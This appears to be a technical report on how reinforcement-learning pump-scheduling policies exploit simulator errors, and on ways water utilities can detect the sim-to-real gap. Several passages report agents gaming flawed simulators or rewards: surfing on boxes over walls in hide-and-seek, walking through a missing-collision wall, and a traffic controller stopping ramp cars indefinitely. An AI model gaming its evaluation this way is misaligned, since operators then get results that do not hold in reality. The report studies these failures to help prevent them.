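$$\mathbb{E}[V_c] \ge \mathbb{E}[V_b] = \mu_b \ge \mathbb{E}[\mu_c].$$

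On average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher, even though each option's estimate is unbiased.

The effect grows with the number of policies compared. If 100 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. With three policies the figure is 0.85, and with 1,000 it is 3.2.

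When the policies are equally good, the utility loses nothing by choosing an overrated one, although the result falls short of the prediction. It can lose something when their true values differ. If one of two policies is better by one standard deviation of the error, the worse one will still look better about 24 percent of the time. The average shortfall is smaller in this case, at 0.44 standard deviations compared with 0.56 for two equally good policies. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some wrong figures in the original paper but confirmed that the expected shortfall shrinks as the true values get further apart.

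The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic for policies trained in one simulator. Two policies that both rely on pump A benefit equally from its overstated flow. If the errors of the 100 policies have a correlation of 0.9, the best-looking policy's score is only about 0.8 standard deviations too high. But a learning algorithm tries far more than 100 policies, and each update moves the policy towards whatever has just scored well. The algorithm can therefore find a favourable error that a random sample would miss.

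Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to robots trained in simulators. They assume that the simulator's uncertain parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction coefficients, come from a probability distribution. They then draw $n$ sets of parameters and train the policy with the highest average return $\hat J_n$ across those versions of the simulator. The *simulation optimization bias* is

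$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi} \hat J_n(\pi)\right] - \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right] \ge 0.$$

The first term is the return we expect after optimising in the sampled simulators. The second is the best average return that any single policy can achieve over the whole distribution.

Suppose the pump delivers either 900 or 1,100 m³ per hour, with equal probability, and the modeller picks one value for the simulator. The best fixed schedule in the simulator then runs the pump for 8.9 or 7.3 hours, an average of 8.1 hours. But if a shortage is unacceptable, the schedule must last 8.9 hours to work at either rate. The average optimised schedule is therefore about 50 minutes shorter than any schedule the utility could safely commit to, even though the modeller's guess about the pump is right on average.

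Muratore and colleagues say that any optimisation method will automatically exploit a simulator's imperfections. Their inequality is slightly weaker, because the bias can be zero if the same policy is best for every set of parameters. They also prove that, on average, the bias shrinks or stays the same as $n$ grows, which is one reason to train on many versions of a simulator. But the proof only covers real systems drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If every version of a hydraulic model shows a valve as open when the real one is closed, adding versions will not remove the resulting bias.

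### States where nobody has checked the model

A learned policy may operate the network in ways that the engineers' checks never covered, and the simulator's accuracy on past data is then weak evidence of its accuracy under the new policy.

Suppose a simulator predicts the flow exactly when one pump runs but overstates it by 10 percent when two run together. If operators used both pumps only 1 percent of the time, the average error in the historical data is 0.1 percent, which most engineers would accept. A policy that runs both pumps for eight hours every night faces an average error of 3.3 percent. The policy may well learn to do this because two pumps deliver 10 percent more water in the simulator than in reality for the same electricity. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate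 model makes mistakes.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of data matters on cartpole, a standard test in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained neural networks to predict the cart's movements, using only data from a controller's own runs. During training, the models got better at predicting the states the controller visited but worse elsewhere, so their error on a grid covering all possible states quickly grew.

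Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) describes an algorithm with a built-in defence against this. The algorithm builds its own model as it explores, and counts a state as known only after trying every action there many times. When planning for reward, it replaces all other states with a single state that gives no reward and that it can never leave, so a plan receives no reward once it enters an unknown state. It makes separate plans for reaching unknown states to learn about them. Hydraulic models don't separate known states from unknown ones. EPANET calculates flows and pressures for any combination of pumps and tank levels the user enters, even if no one has ever measured that combination.

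Unfamiliar conditions can also arise without any change in the policy. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) includes two such cases among the faults it deliberately introduces. In one, a data-centre cooling controller is trained in summer weather and then used in winter. In the other, a traffic-light controller is trained on off-peak traffic and then used at rush hour. Neither case involves a bug in the code. This differs from model exploitation because the policy does not move towards the unfamiliar conditions to score higher.

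### Errors that add up over time

In the tank example, the simulated level rises about 1 mm too much per minute of pumping. Few level sensors would detect an error that small, but after eight hours of pumping the difference is about 50 cm.

The error grows this fast because it always has the same sign. If the simulator were wrong by 1 mm in a random direction each minute, the errors would largely cancel, and the typical difference after eight hours would be a little over 2 cm. Checking one-minute predictions against a noisy sensor could easily fail to distinguish the two cases, even though only the same-sign error does harm, by emptying the tank.

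In simulators that learn from data, errors can also accumulate, because each prediction is the starting point for the next. A small error moves the simulator to a state slightly unlike its training data. Its predictions are less accurate there, so it moves even further from that data. Researchers call this compounding error.

Coblin (2024), in *Calibration Models for Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built several kinds of simulator from the recorded data of a water treatment plant in Alberta, Canada, to choose a learning algorithm's settings without experimenting on the plant. Various kinds worked in simple test environments, but on the plant's sensor data, models that generalise from examples tended to collapse because their prediction errors compounded. A k-nearest-neighbours model, which finds the recorded moments most similar to the current one and predicts from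 what happened next, produced realistic simulated runs over long periods. Coblin scaled it up to a year of data.

This is probably because such a model stays close to what the plant has done. That also makes it less useful for training a controller. If operators never ran two pumps together, for example, the data contains no similar moment to look up. Coblin's task was to predict sensor readings, so the thesis shows that compounding error can ruin a learned simulator of a water plant, but not how it would affect a pumping policy.

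Patel and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem in a distribution network. Part of their system finds past situations similar to the present one and simulates the next 24 hours using the controls that operators chose then. They say simulated tank levels can still go outside their limits, partly because simulation error accumulates and partly because the past situation may not be similar enough. Such simulation error could teach a policy to avoid controls that had worked well in practice.

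Keeping simulated runs short can limit the build-up of error. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a widely used algorithm, MBPO, that starts each run from a state recorded in the real system and simulates only a few steps. But a run of a few minutes will not show whether a tank that fills overnight and empties over the following day will have enough water for the evening.

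### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh also proved the *simulation lemma*, which bounds how far a policy's simulated return can be from its real one. Their version covers a fixed number of steps and requires a more accurate simulator as the number of states and steps grows. Later work mostly uses a simpler version for discounted returns, which we can derive in a few lines.

Suppose that the simulator calculates rewards exactly, that each reward lies between 0 and $R_{max}$, and that the simulator's transition probabilities are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in *total variation*. This means that, for any state and action, it assigns at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to the wrong next states. Then for every policy $\pi$,

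$$|J_{sim}(\pi) - J_{real}(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To see why, let $V(s)$ be the real return of $\pi$ starting from state $s$ and $\hat V(s)$ the simulated return. Each equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average return from the next state, with probabilities $P$ in reality and $\hat P$ in the simulator. When we subtract one from the other, the rewards cancel. What remains can be written as

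$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}\left(\hat P(s'|s) - P(s'|s)\right)\hat V(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s)\left(\hat V(s') - V(s')\right).$$

The first sum is the new error from this step. Every $\hat V(s')$ lies between 0 and $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, the value of earning the maximum reward forever, so shifting a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability changes the average by at most $\varepsilon R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is the error carried over from later steps. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between $\hat V$ and $V$ at any state, then

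$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta,$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R_{max} = 1$, it allows a difference of 99 when the highest possible return is 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why. The derivation lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1 percent of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead keep track of how much the simulated and real distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, or 37 percent after 100 steps in this example. With exact rewards, their bound is

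$$\frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which comes to 49.7.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no better bound is possible under these assumptions. For example, a pumping station might earn 1 in each step while it works and have a 1 percent chance per step of breaking down for good. A simulator that leaves out breakdowns would predict a return of 100, but the real return would be about 50.

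The following table shows both bounds for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R_{max} = 1$ at three values of the discount factor.

| $\gamma$ | Highest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

A one-step error that is almost harmless over a short horizon can therefore be disastrous over a long one. This is a problem for pump scheduling, where a controller that acts every minute needs a discount factor of about 0.999 to take the next morning into account. For the lemma to guarantee a difference of at most 1 percent of the highest possible return, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.00001, and nobody can validate a hydraulic model to that standard.

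Reward errors matter much less than transition errors, because a wrong reward affects the total only once, while a wrong transition can affect every later reward. In the version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), an error of up to $\varepsilon_R$ in each reward adds only $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total can be as high as 100, and an error of 0.01 in each reward adds 1 to the bound.

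Since the lemma applies to every policy, it also limits how much a utility can lose by choosing a policy in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the bound, so model exploitation can't do much damage where the bound is small.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) repeatedly applies the equation for $\hat V(s) - V(s)$ to express the total difference as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's path in the real system. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a related bound that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the simulator. An error in a state the policy never reaches adds nothing to the sum or the bound.

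Total variation is an awkward measure for water networks because most hydraulic simulators predict a single outcome with certainty. If the simulated level is 1 mm above the real one, the simulator has put all its probability on the wrong state. The error $\varepsilon$ is then 1, its maximum, and the lemma gives no useful bound. The equation behind the lemma is still useful because in it the millimetre contributes the difference in $\hat V$ between the two levels. That difference is tiny when the tank is at 6 m but can be large at the 3 m floor, where the penalty begins.

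### When a more accurate simulator gives a worse policy

Making a utility's simulator more accurate can make the policy worse unless the error gets close to zero, even though the lemma might suggest that greater accuracy is always better.

Suppose the simulator overstates the flow from both pumps A and B by 11 percent. Pump A then delivers 1,000 m³ per hour in the simulator and pump B 1,056, compared with 900 and 950 in reality. Training correctly chooses pump B. An engineer then tests pump B and corrects its curve to 950, but leaves pump A's unchanged. The simulator is now more accurate, but training switches to pump A because its simulated flow of 1,000 m³ per hour is higher than pump B's corrected 950.

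Lambert and colleagues use the term *objective mismatch* for the underlying problem that people fit a model to make accurate predictions but then use it to choose actions. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They measured each model's accuracy by likelihood, the probability it assigns to what actually happened, and compared this with the reward a controller earned when it planned with the model. Higher accuracy on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states.

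They also tried to make a model worse for control without making it less accurate. The controller earned a reward of 176 with the original cartpole model. They then adjusted the model's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to lower the reward while penalising any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions before and after the change were similar except around one moment in the run.

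Lambert and colleagues deliberately searched for that damaging change, so we can't infer from their result how often one occurs by accident. Their models were also neural networks, and a hydraulic model can go wrong in far fewer ways because it has to conserve water and lose head along every pipe. But in the pump example, correcting one curve was enough to cause harm, and utilities routinely correct one part of a model at a time.

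Objective mismatch also affects what a learned simulator uses its limited capacity to predict. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an image-prediction model that may learn to predict the background well and ignore a small moving object, because the background fills more of the picture. This can happen even if only the object matters for control. Similarly, a surrogate trained to predict pressure at hundreds of junctions in a water network could be very accurate on average but inaccurate at the one junction where pressure first falls too low.

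An inaccurate simulator can also be good enough for training. Eysenbach and colleagues note that an agent may act in ways that never expose a model's errors. For example, a simulator that models a pipe on one side of a city badly may still be adequate for scheduling pumps on the other side.

### Documented cases

Several studies of infrastructure warn about model exploitation, but clear cases are hard to find because documenting one requires running the policy outside its training simulator and tracing a bad action back to a particular error. Few researchers do this. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11 percent of the studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had tested their controllers in a real building.

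Patel and colleagues claim that simulator errors can teach misleading actions in water networks, but they did not test this by comparing a policy trained in an accurate simulator with one trained in a faulty simulator. Their headline result, that their first controller reduced violations of the tank limits by 93 percent compared with the historical record, does not support the claim either. It compares tank levels from a simulation with levels that operators achieved on the real network, so some of the improvement could come from simulator errors that favour the controller.

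The closest thing to a case from infrastructure is in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023). The study trained heating and cooling controllers in a simplified version of EnergyPlus, a building energy simulator, and then tested them in a more detailed version that stood in for a real building. Two training methods did about equally well in the simplified version, but one transferred better to the detailed version. The paper suggests that the simplified version may have misled training by offering an attractive solution that does not exist in the detailed one. That would be model exploitation, but the paper offers this only as a possible explanation and does not identify the actions involved.

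Other evidence comes from expert warnings. *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (2023), which presents a simulator fitted to a real building, cautions that reinforcement learning agents are prone to learning false patterns from simulators. The live trials that might show this had not yet been run. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 25 specialists on training software to defend computer networks, including those of critical infrastructure. They warn that agents can learn from quirks of a crude simulator, perform very well in it, and then behave poorly and unpredictably on a real network.

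*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists typical bugs in simulators of communication networks and says an agent may discover a bug faster than a person does. One listed bug is calculating throughput from the data users try to send instead of the data that arrives. EPANET's demand-driven analysis has the same flaw when it counts the water customers want as water delivered.

Some well-known examples from traffic control look similar but are caused by a faulty reward, a problem researchers usually call reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a learned controller drives some of the cars that merge onto a simulated motorway, and its reward is the average speed of all vehicles. It learns to stop a car on the ramp indefinitely, so that traffic on the motorway stays fast while the cars on the ramp never get through. The controller would do the same in a perfect traffic simulator, so more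 field data on how cars move would not fix the problem.

The unmistakable examples of agents exploiting simulator errors come from games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The agents found a series of bugs in the physics. After the researchers fixed one that let agents run away forever, the seekers eventually learned to "surf" on top of boxes and get over the walls of the hiders' forts.

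*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares two agents in a test level where one wall lacked the data that makes it solid. A conventional scripted agent followed its navigation system around the wall and never found the shortcut. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learned to walk straight through the wall because that earned more reward.

These cases show that the mechanism is real, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs in water networks. An error in a game's physics engine can let an agent walk through a wall, which anyone watching would recognize as wrong. Errors in a hydraulic model are mostly values that are off by 10 or 30 percent. A policy that exploits one might run a pump for eight hours when it should run for nine, and an operator would have no reason to suspect the schedule.

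## Detecting the gap before and after deployment

Operators may not notice a faulty pump schedule by looking at it, but a utility can compare the simulator's predictions with measurements. The utility can make some of these comparisons before it deploys a policy and others only afterwards.

### Replaying the operators' actions

The simplest test is to replay the operators' past actions in the simulator. An engineer sets the simulated tank to a recorded level, enters the pump switches, valve settings and water consumption from the following hours, and compares the simulated levels and pressures with the measured ones. The *residual* is the measured value minus the simulated value. The worn pump delivers 100 m³ per hour less than the simulated one, so the tank-level residual is −1 mm after a one-minute replay and −50 cm after an eight-hour replay. A replay should therefore cover at least as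 many hours as the policy has to plan ahead.

Replaying recorded data through a simulator takes little computing time. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) describes replays as one of the most effective ways to validate models of power use and cooling. The team replayed 183 days of data from the Frontier supercomputer. Each day took about nine minutes to run, so the whole period took just over a day.

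The German pumping testbed could run a replay, because its code can read the operators' actions from the data and feed them into the simulator. Donâncio and colleagues report that hydraulic specialists validated the simulator. Their paper compares the simulator with measurements only for electricity use, which the simulator underestimates.

A replay can also match the recorded tank levels when the simulator is wrong. A utility that does not meter consumption may calculate it as the volume pumped minus the volume added to the tank. Suppose it takes the volume pumped from the same outdated pump curve that the simulator uses, and the curve overstates the flow by 100 m³ per hour. The calculated consumption is then also 100 m³ too high for every hour of pumping. These two errors cancel in the replay, so it reproduces the tank level exactly. To test the pump curve, the utility needs a flow meter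 on the pump or on the tank's outlet.

### Replaying the right periods

A replay of the whole record mostly tests the simulator on what operators usually do. In the earlier example, the simulator was wrong only when two pumps ran together, so its average error over the whole record was 0.1 percent. But operators ran both pumps for about 88 hours a year, and a replay of only those hours would show the full error of 10 percent.

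To choose which recorded hours to replay, an engineer can run the new policy in the simulator and count how long it spends in each combination of running pumps, total flow and tank level. The engineer then replays the recorded hours that match those combinations. If the policy often uses a combination that the record does not contain, nobody has tested the simulator there, and only a supervised trial on the network can supply the missing data.

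The German record probably has many such gaps. Operators there run pumps in parallel only when demand is exceptionally high, so the record may contain no quiet night with two pumps running. A good match on a busy day does not show that the simulator is accurate on a quiet night, because in the testbed's simulator the head the network requires rises more steeply with flow when demand is low.

### Changing one parameter at a time

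Replays measure how wrong the simulator is, but not whether the error changes what the policy does. An engineer can test that by changing one simulator parameter, retraining the policy and checking whether it chooses a different action.

Suppose pumps A and B have simulated flows of 1,000 and 950 m³ per hour, and the trained policy chooses pump A unless the engineer lowers its simulated flow by more than 5 percent before training. If a recent test measured pump A's flow to within 2 percent, the choice is fairly safe. If the pump curve is ten years old, the utility should measure the pump before relying on the policy. A rougher main downstream would reduce the flow from both pumps by similar amounts and probably leave the choice unchanged, so measuring its roughness is less urgent for this decision.

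Running the already trained policy in the altered simulator shows whether the tank would fall below its floor, but not whether another pump would now be better, so the engineer also needs to retrain the policy there. Training involves random exploration and can produce different policies from the same simulator. The engineer should therefore first repeat the training several times with no parameter changed, to see how much the policy varies.

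Changing one parameter at a time misses errors that matter only in combination. Suppose the simulator gives pump A a flow of 1,000 and pump B a flow of 950. Lowering A's flow by 3 percent, to 970, leaves A ahead, as does raising B's by 3 percent, to 978.5. With both changes together, pump B is better. The test also can't reveal anything the simulator has no parameter for, such as a connection between two mains that is missing from the utility's maps.

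### Running the policy in a second simulator

A second simulator, built independently, can expose errors in parts of the first that nobody thought to vary. The engineer runs the finished policy in the second simulator without further training and compares costs and limit violations with those in the first. The earlier building study did this with two versions of EnergyPlus.

The engineer needs to run several candidate policies and the operators' own routine in both simulators, because a worse result in the second simulator does not by itself make a policy a bad choice. For example, if the second simulator has pump A at 900 m³ per hour, the policy that relies on pump A will use 11 percent more electricity there, but every other policy that uses pump A will look worse too. If the ranking changes between simulators, at least one of them must be wrong about something that affects the decision.

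A good result in a second simulator is more convincing the more independent that simulator is from the first. Two hydraulic models based on the same billing records and pipe maps will have the same demand errors and miss the same closed valves, even if different companies wrote the software. Switching EPANET from demand-driven to pressure-driven analysis tests one assumption but leaves all the other inputs unchanged.

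### Bounding the error over all states

Running a policy in two simulators compares them only in the states that the policy visits. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, propose a way to bound the difference in every state. They start from a simple model $f$ and a more detailed simulator $\hat f$, each of which predicts the next state from the current state $x$ and the control input $u$. A *simulation-gap function* $\gamma$ satisfies

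$$|\hat f(x,u) - f(x,u)| \le \gamma(x,u)$$

for every state and input. If the state has several components, such as the levels of several tanks, each component gets its own function.

To find $\gamma$, they choose sample states so that every possible state lies within $\varepsilon$ of a sample. They run both models for one step from each sample with each input and record the differences. Then they fit a function that is at least as large as every recorded difference and whose maximum is as small as possible. They add a margin $L\varepsilon$ to cover the states between the samples. The constant $L$ limits how fast the difference and the fitted function can change between states.

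Suppose an engineer compares two simulators of the German tank at every whole metre of tank level from 3 m to 10 m, with the same pump and demand. Their predictions for the next hour never differ by more than 6 cm. If the difference can't change by more than 2 cm per metre of tank level, it is at most 7 cm anywhere in this range, because every level is within 0.5 m of a tested one.

Sangeerth and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum and a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. With a controller designed using only the simple robot model, the robot hit obstacles in the detailed simulator. When the design allowed for errors of up to $\gamma$, the robot avoided the obstacles and reached its target. Allowing for the gap also kept the pendulum within its limits, but the new controller could guarantee this only from a smaller set of starting positions.

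Applying this method to a water network would be difficult because the number of samples grows rapidly with the number of tanks. With eight levels per tank, a network with six tanks has about 262,000 combinations of levels, before counting pump settings and demands. The method also assumes that the difference between the models changes smoothly with the state. A control rule that starts a pump when the level drops below 4 m breaks this assumption, because the pump's error appears suddenly between 4.00 and 3.99 m. Sangeerth and colleagues claim a guarantee of 100 percent correctness, but the guarantee depends on $L$, which they estimate from a finite number of samples.

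A more basic limitation is that the bound compares two models. It is informative about a real network only if the detailed simulator is close to reality, which is what the utility wanted to find out. Nobody can set a real network to thousands of chosen tank levels to measure directly how it differs from the simulator.

*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces the earlier method's fitted function with a neural network, so the user no longer has to guess the function's shape. For a robot whose state is just its position on a floor, collecting the data and fitting the function took about a day and a half. The paper leaves applications to real systems for future work.

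### Estimating a policy's value from operating logs

*Off-policy evaluation* does without a simulator. It estimates the return of a new policy from records of what happened under an old one. The basic method, *importance weighting*, counts a recorded day more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely than the operators to take that day's actions. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the formula, which in this report's notation is

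$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t^m|s_t^m)}{\pi_b(a_t^m|s_t^m)}.$$

Here $G_m$ is the return on day $m$, $M$ is the number of days, $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_b(a|s)$ is the probability that the operators take that action in that state.

For example, suppose operators choose one pump each evening, pump A on 80 percent of days and pump B on 20 percent, and the new policy always chooses pump B. Days with pump A get a weight of zero, and days with pump B get a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$. About 20 of 100 days have pump B, so the formula gives roughly the average return on those days, which is the right answer.

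The weights grow quickly as the number of decisions per day increases. If the operators pick the new policy's action with probability 0.8 each hour, they match it for a whole day about 0.5 percent of the time. Three years of records would contain about five such days, each with a weight of about 212. With decisions every minute, even 99 percent agreement would produce a full day of matching actions only about once in two million days.

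The method fails completely if operators follow a fixed rule. If they always pump for nine hours and the new policy always pumps for eight, every recorded day gets a weight of zero, and the estimated return is zero. In the pumping example the reward is the negative of the electricity cost, so zero is better than any schedule could achieve. The *Survey and Tutorial* notes that most industrial controllers are deterministic in this way, and concludes that off-policy evaluation must improve before process industries can use it robustly. It adds that the method assumes unchanged equipment, so records from before a pump wore out describe a different system.

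More elaborate estimators do not recover the missing information. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), which studies systems that rank items for users, says all existing estimators in its field fail drastically if the old policy was fully deterministic. Its solution relies on randomness in users' clicks, which has no obvious equivalent at a pumping station. In the experiments in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025), most methods became less accurate as the share of data from the policy under evaluation shrank.

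Some methods avoid the weights by fitting a value function to the logs, but its estimates for actions missing from the logs are guesses. In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024), two standard algorithms that trained policies on such estimates did well on varied data, but much worse on data from a good controller that had covered few situations. Nothing corrected the estimates for unfamiliar actions, so training drifted towards actions whose value was overestimated.

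The logs may also be inadequate. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a study of software assistants, says importance weighting works only if the logs record each action, its probability and its outcome, and nothing unrecorded affects both the action and the outcome. SCADA records when a pump started, but not how likely the operator was to start another one. If operators start a second pump because someone has phoned to report a burst main, the log will show two pumps running and tank levels falling, but not the burst that caused both.

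*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) combines logs with artificially generated runs to produce confidence intervals for a new policy's return. In tests that included inventory management, robotics and health care, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. But the method's estimate of the average return still relies on importance weights to correct errors in the generated runs, so it can't compensate for missing data on actions that operators never took.

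### Shadow mode

Once the software is connected to the network, the utility can run the policy in *shadow mode*. The policy receives live sensor readings and chooses actions, but the system only records those actions, and operators stay in control.

Shadow mode is good at finding faults that don't appear in a simulator. A tank level might arrive in feet when the policy expects metres, a sensor might drop out for ten minutes, or the policy might respond to a public holiday with an absurd command. Engineers can find all of these in the log without risk to customers. They can also compare demand forecasts with actual demand, because customers use roughly the same amount of water whichever pump fills the tank.

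But shadow mode can't show the consequences of actions that nobody carried out. Suppose operators pump for nine hours a night, while the policy, trained with the wrong pump curve, proposes to stop after eight. Their decisions match for 23 hours out of 24, and the tank stays above 3 m every day because of the ninth hour of pumping, which the policy would have left out. The next evening, the policy again starts from a tank that the operators have filled, so the log never contains the low levels that its own schedule would produce.

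An engineer would need a simulator to calculate what would have happened under the policy's schedule. The simulator used for training would again predict 3 m at the end of the day, because its pump curve is still wrong.

Shadow mode is also difficult if the policy observes its own past actions, as in the German testbed. Engineers could supply the operators' actions, which puts the policy in situations it would not have created. Or they could supply the policy's own proposals, which then don't match the measured tank level.

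Long stretches in which the policy and the operators agree provide some evidence about the consequences of the policy's actions, but replacing the operators during those periods would have changed nothing.

### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

The utility eventually has to let the policy control the pumps, perhaps on a limited number of supervised days. A few days give an imprecise estimate of the policy's average performance. Recent work in robotics improves such estimates by adding simulated runs and using the real ones to correct the simulator's bias.

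Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy $n$ times in reality and simulate each of those runs under matching conditions. They also simulate $N$ further runs with no real counterpart. If $Y_i$ is a real score and $f_i$ a simulated one, their estimate of the average real score is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right).$$

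The first term is the average simulated score, and the second corrects it by the average difference on the paired runs. Suppose a policy's simulated electricity cost averages €400 a day over several hundred days. On 20 trial days, the real cost averages €44 more than the simulated cost for the same days, so the corrected estimate is €444 a day.

In the main experiment, a robot arm picked up various objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90 percent confidence interval had an average width of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Getting an equally narrow interval without simulation would have required at least about a quarter more real trials.

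The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts which runs will go well. In that experiment, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In another set of trials it was about −0.05, and the simulations did not narrow the interval. If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary less than the real scores only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. Below that, this estimate is less precise than one from the real trials alone, even with unlimited simulations.

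*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator for delicate robot tasks. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies a related technique, control variates, to self-driving cars and four-legged robots. Badithela and colleagues caution that intervals based on control variates can be too narrow when there are few real trials. In their test, these intervals contained the true average less often as the number of simulations grew.

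For a water utility, the hardest requirement to meet is that the trials be a random sample of the conditions in which the policy will operate. Twenty trial days in autumn can't correct the simulator's errors in a summer heatwave. Consecutive days are also not independent, because each starts with the water left over from the day before. And an accurate average is little help in detecting rare failures. If a policy causes a shortage on 1 percent of days, there is a 55 percent chance that 60 independent trial days will pass without one.

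### An alarm for small, persistent errors

After the policy takes over, the utility can keep running the simulator alongside the network with the same pump commands and monitor the residuals. The record now includes the policy's own actions, which the earlier tests lacked.

A simple alarm that reacts to large residuals would miss the worn pump. An hour of pumping raises the tank level by 62.5 cm in the simulator but only 56.25 cm in reality. The 6.25 cm difference would not trigger an alarm with a threshold of 10 cm per hour.

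A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls instead. Let $e_t$ be the shortfall in hour $t$. The engineer chooses an allowance $k$ for ordinary errors and a threshold $h$, starts with $S_0 = 0$, and calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k).$$

The alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. Taking the larger of the sum and zero means that a long period of good performance can't build up a credit that would delay a later alarm. With an allowance of 3 cm and a threshold of 10 cm, the sum grows by 3.25 cm an hour:

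| Hour of pumping | Shortfall | $S_t$ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 cm | 3.25 cm | no |
| 2 | 6.25 cm | 6.50 cm | no |
| 3 | 6.25 cm | 9.75 cm | no |
| 4 | 6.25 cm | 13.00 cm | yes |

The alarm sounds in the fourth hour of the first night, when the real tank is 25 cm below the simulated one. Operators still have time to extend the pumping. A second sum with the sign of $e_t$ reversed would detect a tank that fills too fast.

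The allowance determines which errors are too small to trigger the alarm. Engineers often set it to about half the shift they want to detect, so 3 cm suits a shift of 6.25 cm. If the pump delivered only 4 percent less than expected, the shortfall would be 2.5 cm an hour and the sum would stay at zero, even though the tank would end each night 20 cm too low.

Real residuals also fluctuate, which causes false alarms. Suppose the simulator is right on average, but its hourly errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The alarm would sound by mistake about once in 4,000 hours of pumping, or every 500 nights at eight hours a night. With a standard deviation of 6 cm, it would sound by mistake about once in 26 hours, or roughly every third night. Raising the threshold to 39 cm would make false alarms rare again, but detecting the worn pump would then take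 about 12 hours of pumping, so the alarm would not sound until the second night.

It is therefore worth reducing the fluctuations before adjusting the threshold. Ordinary variation in demand can move the German tank's level by about 9 cm in an hour, so residuals based on forecast demand would be too noisy for this alarm. Using metered outflow instead would remove most of that error. False alarms also become more frequent as a utility monitors more points. If it monitors 50 points and each gives a false alarm once in 4,000 hours, operators will get one about every 80 hours and may start to ignore the alarms.

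### Model error, leak or faulty sensor

An alarm means only that the simulator and the measurements disagree. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) describes a system that responds to a mismatch by updating the model's parameters. If the cause is a faulty level gauge, such an update would build the gauge's error into the simulator, so the utility needs to know the cause before updating the model.

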